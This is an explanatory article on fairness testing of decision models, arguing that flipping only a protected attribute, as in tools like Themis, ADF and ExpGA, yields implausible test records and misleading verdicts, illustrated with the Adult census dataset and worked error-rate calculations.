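# Realism of test inputs in fairness testing: why flipping a protected attribute is not enough to show discrimination

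## What does a fairness test do when it flips a protected attribute?

Fairness testing is software testing for discrimination. Testers run a program that makes decisions about people, such as a model that approves or refuses loans, and compare its outputs to see whether it treats people differently because of characteristics like sex, race or age. The survey *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 100 papers on the subject, 89% of them published since 2019.

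A common test is to change one entry in an application and see whether the model's decision changes. Suppose a bank's model approves a $10,000 loan for a 35-year-old man with a steady job and some savings. The tester changes the entry for sex from male to female, leaves everything else the same, and runs the model again. If the model now refuses the loan, the changed entry must have caused the refusal.

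Sex is a *protected attribute* here, meaning a characteristic on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. The man's application is the *base case* and the woman's is its *counterpart*. Because the model gave them different decisions, the two form a *discriminatory pair*. The software testing literature calls the base case an "individual discriminatory instance". A *flip-only test* changes only the protected attribute and compares the two outputs. Some of the other inputs may still carry information about sex, such as the word "husband" in a field for family relationship. Such an input is a *proxy*.

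The formal condition has three parts. Write a record as a list of attribute values, x, and the model's decision on it as f(x). Following Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, x and a second record x′ are a discriminatory pair if:

- x and x′ differ in at least one protected attribute;
- x and x′ are equal in every other attribute;
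- f(x) ≠ f(x′).

For models that return a score, *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) replaces the last line with the requirement that the two scores differ by more than a threshold γ, which the tester chooses.

Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, give the example of a model that uses age and three coded attributes (family relationship, type of employer and occupation) to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. It predicts no for the record (23, 1, 3, 7) and yes for (33, 1, 3, 7). The pair meets all three conditions, so Du and Chen count it as a fairness bug. The definition makes no allowance for the fact that many people would expect a 33-year-old to earn more than a 23-year-old in the same occupation. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, used "discrimination" in a neutral sense, for any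 effect of a chosen input on the output, and left it to the people responsible for the software to decide which effects are wrong.

### Individuals and groups, treatment and outcomes

Individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar people. A flip-only test checks a narrow version of it, in which "similar" means identical apart from the protected attribute. Group fairness compares whole populations. Statistical parity, one common version, requires a lender to approve the same proportion of men as of women.

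A model can satisfy one and fail the other. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a lender that gives loans to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and to a random 30% of purple applicants. The approval rates match, but savings affect the decision only for green applicants.

American discrimination law makes a related distinction between *disparate treatment*, which means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, and *disparate impact*, in which a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than another. The two have different standards of proof.

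Outcomes can be unequal even when the protected attribute is not an input. In 2016 Amazon used software to choose which parts of the United States would get free same-day delivery. Galhotra and colleagues recount that the software left out minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood was included, although it did not explicitly consider race. A test that only flips the protected attribute would have had no race input to change. Udeshi and colleagues describe the same mechanism in lending, where a model with no field for ethnicity can still infer it from the address if ethnic groups live in particular parts of a city.

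### The Adult dataset

Much of the evidence about these tests comes from models trained on one old table of census data. The University of California, Irvine (UCI) hosts it in its public repository of machine learning datasets. UCI's *Adult* (1996) page lists 48,842 records, each describing one person, and the task is to predict whether that person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. There are 14 attributes:

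- age, sex, race and native country;
- education, once as a level and once as a number;
- marital status, and relationship within the family;
- type of employer, occupation and hours worked per week;
- capital gains and capital losses;
- a survey weight.

Several of these attributes overlap. The relationship attribute has six possible values, including "Husband" and "Wife", so a tester who flips only the sex of a married man gets a record that lists the person as female and as a "Husband".

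Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the Adult data to a supplement of the 1994 Current Population Survey and counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used it. They also found the $50,000 threshold an odd place to divide the population, because in 1994 it stood at the 76th percentile of income overall but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Few women in the data therefore earn more than that, and a standard logistic regression classifies 92.7% of the women correctly, compared with 85% of everyone. Many of the fairness results they re-ran changed substantially when they moved the threshold. They published replacement datasets from newer census surveys, one of which has 1.66 million records for the same income question. Despite the criticism, Du and Chen were still using Adult in 2025.

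### Themis and the share of decisions that flip

Galhotra and colleagues built the first well-known tool for automating the flip. Themis works from a schema, which is a list of the attributes and the values each may take. It draws a record from the schema uniformly at random, runs the model, then tries the other values of the protected attribute until the decision changes or the values run out. The score is the share of sampled records for which some change of the protected attribute alters the decision. Sampling stops when the margin of error,

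z × √(p(1 − p) / r),

drops below a tolerance that the user sets. Here p is the share so far, r is the number of records drawn, and z depends on the confidence level. At a share of 11%, a confidence level of 99% and a tolerance of five percentage points, about 260 records are enough.

The team trained 20 program instances on Adult or on a German credit dataset, then ran Themis on them. Twelve used methods other researchers had designed to avoid discrimination. The most striking result came from a decision tree whose training was supposed to remove discrimination by sex. On Adult, its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but flipping sex changed its prediction for 11.27% of records.

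Both figures can be true because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the group comparison. If the estimates are exact, about 5.9% of records did better as one sex and about 5.4% did better as the other. The difference between those shares is the group gap, and their sum is the share that flipped. This is a good reason to test individuals as well as groups, but it is weaker evidence about people in the census, because Themis computed both figures on random combinations of attribute values. Themis can also compute its scores on records that represent a real population, if the tester supplies them, but Galhotra and colleagues did not evaluate that option.

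An ordinary software test needs an *oracle*, a way to know the correct output. Loan applications often have none, because nobody knows whether an applicant the bank refused would have repaid. A flip-only test doesn't need an oracle, since the tester only checks whether two outputs match. The rule that they should match is an example of a metamorphic relation, a known relationship between the outputs for related inputs. With this rule, a computer can generate and judge thousands of tests, and Themis does so without access to the program's source code.

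The other attraction is experimental control. A tester can change only the sex entry in a loan applicant's record, whereas nobody can change only the sex of a real applicant. If the model is deterministic, any change in the decision is then an effect of that edit, and no statistical adjustment is needed. Chen and colleagues call the property "causal fairness" for this reason. They note that it is convenient but ignores possible relationships between the protected attribute and the other attributes. The causal claim therefore covers how the model responds to an entry in a record, but not how being a woman affects the rest of an application.

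### From sampling to searching

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the share of discriminatory cases, but it collects examples slowly. Du and Chen put the number of possible Adult records at 4.81 billion, compared with 45,222 available ones, and discriminatory pairs may be concentrated in a few small regions of that space. The tools that followed Themis therefore search in two phases. A *global* phase looks for discriminatory base cases anywhere in the input space, and a *local* phase looks for more of them nearby.

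Udeshi and colleagues introduced this design in 2018 with a tool called Aequitas. Its global phase samples records at random, much as Themis does. If 1% of all possible records are discriminatory, 500 random draws will find at least one more than 99% of the time, which gives the local phase a starting point. The local phase takes each discriminatory record, raises or lowers an unprotected attribute by one unit, and repeats the flip. Udeshi and colleagues reasoned that most models give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the neighbours of a discriminatory record are likely to be discriminatory too. The most effective version of Aequitas more often chooses the attributes and directions that have already produced discriminatory cases.

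Zhang and colleagues designed ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder) for neural networks. It replaces most of the guessing with gradients, which measure how strongly a model's output responds to a small change in each input. In the global phase, ADF starts from a real record and picks the counterpart whose output differs most from that record's. It then changes both records in the same way, choosing attributes and directions that should widen the difference. In the local phase, it gives priority to changes that barely affect the output, so that the two decisions stay different.

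Their worked example uses a man's record from the Adult dataset. Flipping his sex did not change the prediction. ADF then changed five other entries, including hours per week (from 40 to 41) and native country (from "missing" to a particular country). After those edits, flipping his sex did change the prediction, so the edited record became the first one the tool counted as discriminatory. The local phase then changed the hours back to 40, which produced a second discriminatory record.

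ExpGA, which Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022) presented in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, needs only the model's predicted probabilities, not its gradients. It first uses an explanation method to rank the attributes of a record by their influence on the decision, and keeps the records in which the protected attribute ranks high. A genetic algorithm then creates new records from these. It favours records whose predicted probability changes most when the protected attribute flips, swaps stretches of values between pairs of records, and changes some single values at random. After each round, it checks which new records are discriminatory.

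### Why the count became the measure of success

Researchers wanted many such cases so that they could use them to repair models. Udeshi and colleagues added some of the generated cases to the training data and retrained the models, which cut the share of discriminatory inputs by up to 94% for certain decision trees. Zhang and colleagues reported an average reduction of 57.2% on tabular data. They argued that a few examples are often not enough and that a tester should generate as many as possible, so they judged tools by the number of discriminatory records found, the share of attempts that succeeded, and the time taken.

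Fan and colleagues ran three of the tools for one hour each on the same neural network, trained on Adult. The table shows how many discriminatory records each tool found and, in brackets, what share of its generated records were discriminatory.

| Protected attribute | ExpGA | ADF | Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 141,049 (28.7%) | 24,974 (21.5%) | 1,797 (2.1%) |
| Age | 29,467 (67.8%) | 21,795 (54.3%) | 1,107 (9.0%) |
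| Race | 30,171 (33.4%) | 8,097 (17.1%) | 551 (2.5%) |

The results show that ExpGA is much the fastest search tool, but they are nearly useless as a description of the model. The network was the same in every column, yet the number of cases of sex discrimination varies by a factor of 78. The attribute ranking also depends on the measure used. With all three tools, sex ranks first by count and age ranks first by share. A likely reason is that age has more values to try, which slows the search and gives each record more chances to flip.

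The counts also contain many near-copies. In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, ADF's global phase found 334 discriminatory records in 1,000 attempts, and Aequitas's found 37. Local search around such records raised the totals to 47,644 and 2,930. So more than 98% of the cases in each total were neighbours of a case already found, often differing from it as little as in the earlier example, where a man's working week went from 41 hours to 40. A raw count depends on how long the search ran and how well it was targeted, whereas the share Themis reports is a fixed property of a model and a schema.

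### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Themis and Aequitas now serve mostly as reference points, but flipping the protected attribute is still standard. Du and Chen define the goal of fairness testing as finding as many unique discriminatory instances as possible. They treat ADF, ExpGA, EIDIG, NeuronFair, SG and BREAM as state-of-the-art generators. Their CausalFT is an add-on for such generators. During the search, it lets the two records also differ in the attribute with the strongest causal link to the protected attribute, but the final pairs must still differ only in the protected attribute. CausalFT improved the underlying generator in 1,209 of 1,296 experimental settings, and one measure of improvement was the number of discriminatory instances found.

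*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) likewise compares search algorithms partly by how many discriminatory instances each finds and how soon it finds the first. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) comes from a different tradition, statistical tests on groups. It criticises such work for typically reporting that discriminatory instances exist without quantifying the statistical significance of disparities between groups.

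Some newer tools try to determine whether any discriminatory pair exists. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, join two copies of a neural network so that they share every input except the protected attributes. A constraint solver then looks for an input on which the copies give different outputs. If it checks every possible path without finding one, and the encoding of the network is exact, then no discriminatory pair exists among the records that the encoding allows. No amount of sampling can guarantee this. The search takes a lot of computation, however, and Huang and colleagues report a run that hits its time limit as inconclusive.

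New work in August 2026 still started from the flip. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) describes a method that takes each record in an existing dataset, changes its protected attribute to make the counterpart, and checks whether the outcome changes. For neural networks, the method also uses an implementation of Themis, which first appeared nine years earlier.

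## How do generated tests come to describe people who could not exist?

A flip-only test compares two records, and either can be implausible. The base case may be implausible if a tool invented or edited it. Even if the base case describes a real person, changing the protected attribute can produce a counterpart who could not exist.

In Themis, both the base case and its flipped counterpart can be unrealistic, because Themis generates its base cases. ADF's base cases can be unrealistic too, because it edits real records before it counts them. When a tester flips unedited records from a real dataset, as in *Fairness Invariants*, usually only the counterpart might be unrealistic.

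The second record in Adult, in the copy on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, describes a 50-year-old self-employed man whose relationship entry is "Husband". Flipping only his sex turns a plausible record into an impossible one, a female husband. Changing "Husband" to "Wife" would fix the new record, but the pair would no longer meet the flip-only definition because the two records would then differ in more than sex. The same problem arises for every husband in Adult.

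### Out of range, contradictory or just rare

Some implausible records contain a value outside any real range. Others combine values that are each possible but cannot occur together. A third kind is possible but very rare, and these records need different handling because the people they describe may exist.

Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that existing tools can generate tests with out-of-range values, such as a 10-year-old who gets a loan. They attribute this to tools that alter inputs without explicitly limiting the size of the change. A hospital patient can be 10, so the right range depends on the people the system will be used for. The Adult dataset contains nobody under 17 because, according to UCI, its creators kept only people over 16. Du and Chen therefore allow only ages from 17 to 90, the range in the data. Such a limit is easy to apply, but it checks only one value at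 a time.

A contradictory record passes every such check. "Female" and "Husband" are both ordinary values in Adult, and only the combination is wrong. The rule is stricter for Adult's two education columns, where each of the 16 labels goes with exactly one number. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) treats any mismatch between the two as invalid, however rare.

Neither a person nor an algorithm can tell from the data alone whether a missing combination of attributes is impossible or merely too rare to have turned up, as Platzer and Krchova (2022) point out in *Rule-adhering synthetic data*. They looked for rules that the Adult dataset seems to obey. One was that husbands are male and wives are female, but 4 of the 48,842 records break it. They took this to mean that such people are possible but very rare. The four records could also be mistakes, since the U.S. Census Bureau (2022) cites earlier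 research in which a small share of people in opposite-sex couples had misreported their sex. The data can't show which explanation is right.

Whether a flipped record describes a possible person also depends on how the form words its categories. The U.S. Census Bureau (2015) describes surveys that use a single category, "Husband/wife/spouse", and identify same-sex couples from the recorded sex of both partners. Flipping one partner's sex produces a contradiction in Adult, but in these surveys it turns an opposite-sex couple into a same-sex couple, which is less common but possible.

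People also disagree about which combinations of attributes are impossible. In *FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024), 17 students constructed counterparts by hand, and some thought a separated person could still be a husband or wife. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) includes a rule for the Adult dataset that no self-employed person should have the relationship entry "Own-child", although a self-employed adult can live with their parents.

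Discarding every unusual test input may remove the people whom the model treats worst. Du and Chen set no rules on how the protected attribute may combine with other attributes, on the grounds that such rules can themselves discriminate. Their example is a very talented student who graduates from university at an unusually young age. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026), which concerns privacy in conversational agents, takes a similar approach to personal profiles. Its instructions are to flag a child with a PhD or a pregnancy in a male profile, but never values that are merely uncommon, and to avoid judgements based on stereotypes.

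### How many random records contradict themselves?

We can calculate how often the base case fails for a tool that samples at random. UCI lists two values for sex, six for relationship and seven for marital status, which makes 2 × 6 × 7 = 84 combinations. If the tool picks each value independently and uniformly, all 84 are equally likely.

- The relationship is "Husband" or "Wife" in 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 of them.
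- The sex matches the relationship in half of those, which leaves 14.
- Two of the seven marital statuses describe a person who is married and living with a spouse: "Married-civ-spouse" and "Married-AF-spouse", for a spouse in the armed forces. That leaves 4 consistent combinations.

The other 24 contradict the entry "Husband" or "Wife" in sex, marital status or both. They make up 24/84, or 2/7, of all records.

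The share depends on which marital statuses the tester accepts for a husband or wife. *Beyond Distribution Matching* requires only that the person is or was married, while Platzer and Krchova's rule accepts only "Married-civ-spouse". The table applies each rule along with the same check on sex.

| Marital statuses accepted for a husband or wife | Contradictory combinations (of 84) | Share of records |
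|---|---|---|
| Any except "Never-married" | 16 | 19.0% |
| "Married-civ-spouse" or "Married-AF-spouse" | 24 | 28.6% |
| "Married-civ-spouse" only | 26 | 31.0% |

These figures cover only three attributes. If the tester also keeps both education columns, independent sampling gives 15 records in 16 an education number that does not match the education label. Only 1/16 × 5/7, or about 4.5%, of records pass both checks. Dropping one education column removes this mismatch, but the marriage problem remains because relationship and marital status carry different information.

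Some rules matter less. Platzer and Krchova also found that everyone in Adult with a doctorate or professional degree seems to be at least 25, but only about 1.4% of random records would break that rule if ages were drawn uniformly from 17 to 90.

### Real base cases, impossible counterparts

Starting from real people avoids nearly all of these contradictions in the base case but does not prevent them in the counterpart. According to a profile of Adult's training file by the data-tools company YData (2025), the file's 32,561 people include 13,193 husbands and 1,568 wives, who together make up 45.3% of the records. Flipping only sex contradicts each husband's and wife's relationship entry, except in any of the four odd records that are in this file.

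Real base cases produce this contradiction more often than random ones. In 33% of randomly generated pairs, the entry is "Husband" or "Wife". Each of those pairs contains one man and one woman with the same entry, so at least one record must be wrong. With real base cases, the share of faulty pairs rises to 45%, because spouses are more common in the census data than in a uniform draw.

Flipping men to women produces an impossible person about four times as often as flipping women to men, because about 61% of the men in the file are husbands, while only about 15% of the women are wives.

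No other attribute in Adult strictly contradicts a person's race, so flipping race produces at worst an unusual combination, such as an uncommon pairing of race and native country. Changing age is a bigger problem. The file contains 989 people with a doctorate or professional degree, and a tester who tries every age from 17 upwards gives each of them a 17-year-old counterpart with the same degree.

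Du and Chen try to keep CausalFT's test pairs realistic by matching each edited record with one from the original test data. They argue that this ensures compliance with rules that link several attributes, but it ensures at most that one record in each pair is real. If that record describes a male husband and the test changes sex, the other must describe a female husband.

### Why searching makes matters worse

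Random sampling produces implausible records by accident. The search tools that replaced it have a further problem because, as Chen and colleagues observe, a generated case only has to produce the intended change in the output to count as effective.

DICE, a search tool for neural networks, is a clear example. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, designed it to measure how severely a model discriminates as well as whether it does. DICE takes a record and tries every combination of protected values, which for Adult means 90 versions of the same person (two sexes, five races and nine age groups). It then sorts the model's scores for those versions into groups of similar scores, and searches for the record that maximises

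k + (1 − e^(−0.1δ)).

Here k is the number of groups and δ is the largest distance between them. The second term is always less than 1, so it only breaks ties between records with the same k. The formula doesn't measure whether a record could describe a real person. DICE begins with real records and edits their unprotected attributes to raise the score. In an hour on the Adult dataset, it generated 230,593 test cases, about seven times the number of real records available as starting points.

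Small edits don't guarantee realism either. One-unit steps make sense for hours worked but not for family relationships, which many tools also store as numbers. If a tool numbers Adult's relationship categories in the order UCI lists them, one step up from "Own-child" is "Husband". That step turns a never-married 17-year-old who lives with his parents into a never-married 17-year-old husband, and the tool treats the two records as close neighbours.

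Possible records also far outnumber real ones. Du and Chen examine eight datasets and count between 9.2 million and 4.13 quadrillion possible records for each. The smallest count is for a table of law students, which has one real record for about every 440 possible ones. The largest is for a census table called KDD, which has one for every 14.5 billion. A search that scores only changed decisions has nothing to keep it near the real records. These ratios do not show that the other records are implausible, however, since most people who could exist are not in any dataset.

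In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier two-phase tools generate records that drift from the real data, which can give a false estimate of a model's fairness. They proposed statistical measures of "naturalness" to detect the drift.

### Why outputs far from the data are unreliable

An impossible record, such as a female husband, is a poor test of whether a model treats men and women alike, because training gives the model little or no information about such a record. Training adjusts a model to fit its examples, so where there are none, the output depends on the type of model and on incidental details of how it was trained. For instance, if the training data contains no children, a decision tree whose lowest age split is at 25 puts a 10-year-old in the same branch as a 24-year-old, while a neural network may extend whatever trend it found among the youngest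 adults.

The same thing happens with contradictory records, even though each value is familiar. Imagine a lender that trains a model only on married applicants, with two inputs: sex, and whether the person is a husband or a wife. The model gives each applicant a score and approves those with at least 55 points. In the training data, husbands should score 60 and wives 50. A simple model for this is

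score = 50 + a × male + b × husband,

where "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and "husband" is 1 for husbands and 0 for wives. Every man in the data is a husband and every woman is a wife, so the data determine only that a + b = 10. They say nothing about how to divide the ten points. Model A puts all ten on sex, and model B puts all ten on the relationship entry.

| Applicant | In the training data? | Model A (a = 10, b = 0) | Model B (a = 0, b = 10) |
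|---|---|---|---|
| Male husband | Yes | 60, approved | 60, approved |
| Female wife | Yes | 50, refused | 50, refused |
| Female husband | No | 50, refused | 60, approved |
| Male wife | No | 60, approved | 50, refused |

Both models approve every real man and refuse every real woman. Yet a test that flips only the sex input changes all of model A's decisions and none of model B's. The test correctly shows that only model A uses that input, but it is useless as a guide to how the lender treats women, because model B passes while refusing every one of them.

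Any other split that adds up to ten would fit equally well, including 20 points for being male and minus 10 for being a husband. The choice may depend on a technical setting, such as the common one that penalises large squared weights and would favour five points each.

A model trained on Adult has more evidence, because the data include unmarried men and women, whose records give some information about sex separately from marriage. But a flexible model can learn one effect of sex for single people and another for spouses, and at most four records in the dataset bear directly on what it should predict for a female husband or a male wife. Yu and colleagues checked by hand and found that some verdicts on Adult reverse when the test changes the relationship entry to match the new sex, instead of flipping sex alone.

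Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, note that a model may fail a fairness check because its training data contained too few similar people, and they suggest retraining it on more data. This is reasonable for a rare kind of applicant, such as a very young graduate, but nobody can collect more data for a contradictory record because no such people exist.

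## How often does flipping alone give the wrong verdict?

Counting a flip-only test's errors requires a better verdict to compare it with. Yu and colleagues produced one by hand using their tool, FairLay-ML, which lets a user edit either record in a test pair and rerun the model. They used a method similar to Themis to generate test cases for a model trained on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, and picked 100 uniformly at random. They then judged how natural each case was and adjusted the entries that should change with sex, for example from "Husband" to "Wife".

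They report a false positive rate of 20.4%, a true negative rate of 79.6%, a false negative rate of 27.5% and a true positive rate of 72.5%. The first two add up to 100%, as do the last two, so each pair describes a separate group. The flip wrongly flagged 20.4% of the cases that were fair after correction and missed 27.5% of the cases that were discriminatory after correction.

Yu and colleagues do not give the underlying counts, but only one way of dividing 100 cases into whole numbers fits all four percentages.

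| | Fair after correction | Discriminatory after correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip changed the decision | 10 | 37 | 47 |
| Flip did not change the decision | 39 | 14 | 53 |
| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

Flipping the attribute alone gave the wrong verdict in 24 of 100 cases. It still got the overall share about right, flagging 47% of cases when 51% were discriminatory, because the false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out.

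Both rates are imprecise because there were so few cases. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 12% to 34% for false positives and from about 17% to 41% for false negatives. These intervals account only for sampling error. The reference verdicts are also open to dispute, since they rest on the researchers' own view of what should change with a person's sex. When the researchers asked students to construct counterparts for a similar record, the answers varied widely.

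### The cleaner who stopped being a husband

One of the false positives concerns a Black man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner. His country is unknown and his relationship entry is "Husband". The model gave these predictions:

| Record | Sex | Relationship | Predicted income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Male | Husband | Over $50,000 |
| Flip-only counterpart | Female | Husband | $50,000 or less |
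| Corrected counterpart | Female | Wife | Over $50,000 |

A flip-only test therefore flags the man's record, but after the correction the husband and the wife get the same prediction.

A little algebra shows how the two verdicts can differ. Write f = 1 for a prediction over $50,000 and f = 0 otherwise, and leave out the entries that stay the same. Then

f(male, husband) − f(female, wife) = [f(male, husband) − f(female, husband)] + [f(female, husband) − f(female, wife)].

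The left side compares two people who could exist. Flipping alone measures just the first bracket on the right. For the cleaner, the first bracket is 1 and the second is −1, so they cancel and the test's flag is a false positive. If the first bracket is 0 and the second is not, the test misses a real difference.

The false flag still shows that the model responds to the sex entry. In this record, the entry "Wife" made up for the loss, but an unmarried woman has no such entry. If the model uses sex in the same way for single people, an unmarried female cleaner could get a worse prediction than an unmarried male one, and no correction to the relationship entry would remove the difference. A tester who finds a pair like this should therefore try the flip on unmarried people before dismissing the pair.

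### How far to trust a flag

In the sample of 100, 37 of the 47 flags were right, or 79%. That figure depends heavily on how common discrimination was among the cases. If p is the share of cases that are truly discriminatory, and the two error rates stay the same, the share of flags that are right is

0.725p / (0.725p + 0.204(1 − p)).

If 100 of 1,000 cases are discriminatory, flipping the protected attribute catches about 73 of them but also flags about 184 of the 900 fair cases, so only 28% of the flags are correct.

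| Truly discriminatory | Flagged by the flip | Flags that are right | Unflagged cases that are discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 26% | 28% | 4% |
| 25% | 33% | 54% | 10% |
| 50% | 46% | 78% | 26% |

Most flags are false when discrimination is rare, though a clean result is then fairly reliable. If discrimination is common, most flags are correct, but a quarter of the clean results are wrong. These figures are also uncertain because the sample is small. With a discrimination rate of 10%, the share of correct flags could be anywhere from about 19% to 40%, depending on where the false positive rate falls in its confidence interval.

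These rates can't hold for every model. With a false positive rate of 20.4% and a true positive rate of 72.5%, flipping would flag at least a fifth of all cases, even for a perfectly fair model. When Galhotra and colleagues flipped sex in the Adult dataset, the decision tree they tested changed its prediction for only 11.27% of records, so at least one of the two rates must have been lower for that model. The table is useful for seeing how far a flag can be trusted at different values of p, but its error rates are a poor guide to those of other models.

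A tester can avoid guessing p by drawing a random sample of the flagged pairs and correcting them by hand. The share still flagged after correction directly estimates the share of all flags that are right. Flags from a search tool need the same check, however many there are.

Other developers of testing tools have acknowledged the problem without quantifying it. Monjezi and colleagues wrote that unrealistic counterparts add false positives and called the result "an overapproximation of discrimination". *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* includes a similar warning about "unrealistic or imaginary" counterparts.

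Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) report a much larger count for text in *HINTER*. They tested 18 language models, including older ones such as BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, on film reviews and legal documents. Their tool replaces words linked to two protected attributes at once, such as race and gender, and checks whether the model classifies the edited text differently. It also compares the grammar of the two texts and discards an edit that, for example, puts "him" where the original had "his". Of 8,383,471 apparent bias errors, 90.71% came from edits that failed this grammar check. The comparable figure in Yu and colleagues' sample is 21% (10 false flags out of 47).

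The difference reflects the method of editing more than it reflects text and tables in general. Swapping words from a long list without regard to the sentence produces a lot of broken English. The grammar check used as the reference is also weaker than human judgement, since it can pass an edit that changes the meaning. One reviewer in the study remarks that British moviegoers will recognise a member of Cannon and Ball, a British comedy duo. The tool changed "British" to "Pakistani", which is just as grammatical but makes the remark much less likely to be true. In another review, which praised an animated film about cats, it changed "funny and cute" to "funny and manly". After these edits and a second edit to each review, GPT-3.5 changed its verdict on both, and Souani and colleagues counted both changes as bias. Some of the remaining 9% of errors may therefore also be false.

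### What the flip misses

The clearest false negatives come from programs that, like Amazon's delivery software, never read the protected attribute, so a flip cannot change their decisions.

*Fairness Invariants* works through a small hiring program of this kind. It reads only the rank of an applicant's college, where a lower number is better, and their years of experience. It hires anyone whose college ranks 5 or better, and anyone else for whom

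years of experience − college rank > −5.

A second program simulates the applicants and adds five to the college rank of everyone in one ethnic group. Suppose an applicant from outside that group has 13 years of experience and a college ranked 17. Their experience minus their college rank is −4, so the hiring program accepts them. Their counterpart in the disadvantaged group has the same experience but a college ranked 22, which lowers the difference to −9, and the hiring program rejects them.

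Among 30,000 simulated applicants, the decision changed for 2,250 (7.5%) when the method adjusted college rank along with ethnicity. A flip-only test would have found no changes. The demonstration is unusually clear because the simulation's code defines exactly how ethnicity affects college rank, which nobody knows exactly for real applicants.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, came closer to a real case. They used survey data on 21,790 applicants to American law schools and wrote an admission rule based on the entry requirements of a top school:

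0.6 × undergraduate grade average + 0.4 × admission test score > 20.8.

Race and sex do not appear in the rule, so flipping either one alone cannot change a decision. A causal model was then used to estimate the grades and test score that each non-white applicant would have had if white. Using these estimates changed the decision for 231 people, or 6.6% of the non-white applicants. Doing the same for sex changed the decision for 56 women, or 0.6%.

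These numbers are only as reliable as the causal model. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that there is no ground truth for the model, and describe such a model as an agreed view of the problem that need not be correct. A model that gave race a smaller effect on test scores would produce fewer cases.

One could also fairly object to calling these results errors, because the admission rule does treat two applicants with the same grades and scores alike, and a flip-only test is right about that. The test is wrong only if the tester also wants to know whether race made a difference through grades and scores. A lawyer might call treating two such applicants differently disparate treatment, and see an effect through grades and scores as closer to disparate impact. A clean flip-only result addresses only disparate treatment, and if the program has no race input, reading its list of inputs would show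 the same thing.

Flipping can miss bias for the same reason in models that do read the protected attribute. Du and Chen estimated a causal graph for Adult in which age affects marital status and marital status affects income. A model trained on this data can favour older people partly because more of them are married, and changing only the age entry leaves that part of the advantage in place. In a dataset of law students, they found that admission test score had the strongest causal link to race of any non-protected attribute. The link measured 4.75 on their scale, about twice the value for the next attribute.

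The average correlation between attributes can be low even when one attribute almost determines another. In the Adult dataset, for example, the relationship attribute almost determines sex for husbands and wives. Xiao and colleagues checked their datasets for correlations, found an average of 0.09 on Adult, and concluded that the protected attributes were not significantly correlated with any others. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which also depends on the order of the values, but categories such as "Husband" and "Own-child" have no natural order.

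A search can also miss discriminatory cases because it never reaches them, which is the kind of false negative Monjezi and colleagues warn about. More computing time helps with these misses, but not with discrimination through a proxy, because a flip-only test could try every possible record and still hold the proxy fixed each time it flips the protected attribute.

### Random records can hide discrimination against real people

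The errors described so far come from the counterpart. The choice of base cases also matters, and implausible base cases do not always exaggerate the problem.

Xiao and colleagues trained neural networks on four datasets. For each network, they measured the share of discriminatory records in a large random sample of possible inputs and in the original dataset. They wanted to see how much retraining improved the networks, but the figures from before retraining are also useful for comparing random records with real ones. The Credit dataset describes German loan applicants, Bank covers a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, and Meps is an American survey of medical spending.

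| Dataset and protected attribute | Random records | Real records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 7.13% | 16.31% | 2.3 |
| Adult, age | 10.72% | 26.92% | 2.5 |
| Meps, gender | 7.78% | 11.72% | 1.5 |
| Credit, gender | 14.09% | 15.50% | 1.1 |
| Bank, age | 25.79% | 27.94% | 1.1 |
| Credit, age | 41.96% | 42.17% | 1.0 |

In all six rows, flipping the protected attribute changed the decision more often for real records than for random ones. On the Adult dataset, the rate for random records was less than half the rate for real ones.

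A likely reason is that a flip can change a decision only if the record is already close to the model's dividing line. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work finding that this line tends to run near most of the real data. Random records can be far from it. For instance, most people in Adult have no capital gains, but a record drawn uniformly at random nearly always has some. A large gain may be enough for the model to predict a high income whatever the person's race.

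The large gaps between the two rates come from Adult, and other datasets may not have them. The rates are close on both Bank and Credit. Credit is weak evidence either way, because the network classified all 600 of its records correctly and Xiao and colleagues say that it had overfitted, or fitted the details of those records too closely. They report no such problem for Bank.

The comparison used real records but still created their counterparts by flipping only the protected attribute, so the higher figures are imperfect measurements of discrimination. On the Adult dataset, the result for race is easier to interpret than the result for age, which may include cases wrongly flagged because the counterpart was unrealistic, such as a teenager with a doctorate. Neither figure includes bias that works only through proxies for race or age.

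*Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022) offers a second comparison, between 1,000 randomly chosen records and 1,000 taken in turn from clusters of similar records in the dataset. On Adult, the discriminatory share rose from 2.1% to 7.4% for race, from 3.4% to 17.1% for age and from 0.7% to 4.9% for gender. On Bank it was almost unchanged, at 2.9% and 2.8%. This looks like the same pattern, but it may have a different cause. The paper describes the random records in one place as coming from the input data and in another as covering the entire input space. If they came from the data, both samples were real, and the rates differ because taking records cluster by cluster gives small, unusual groups more weight.

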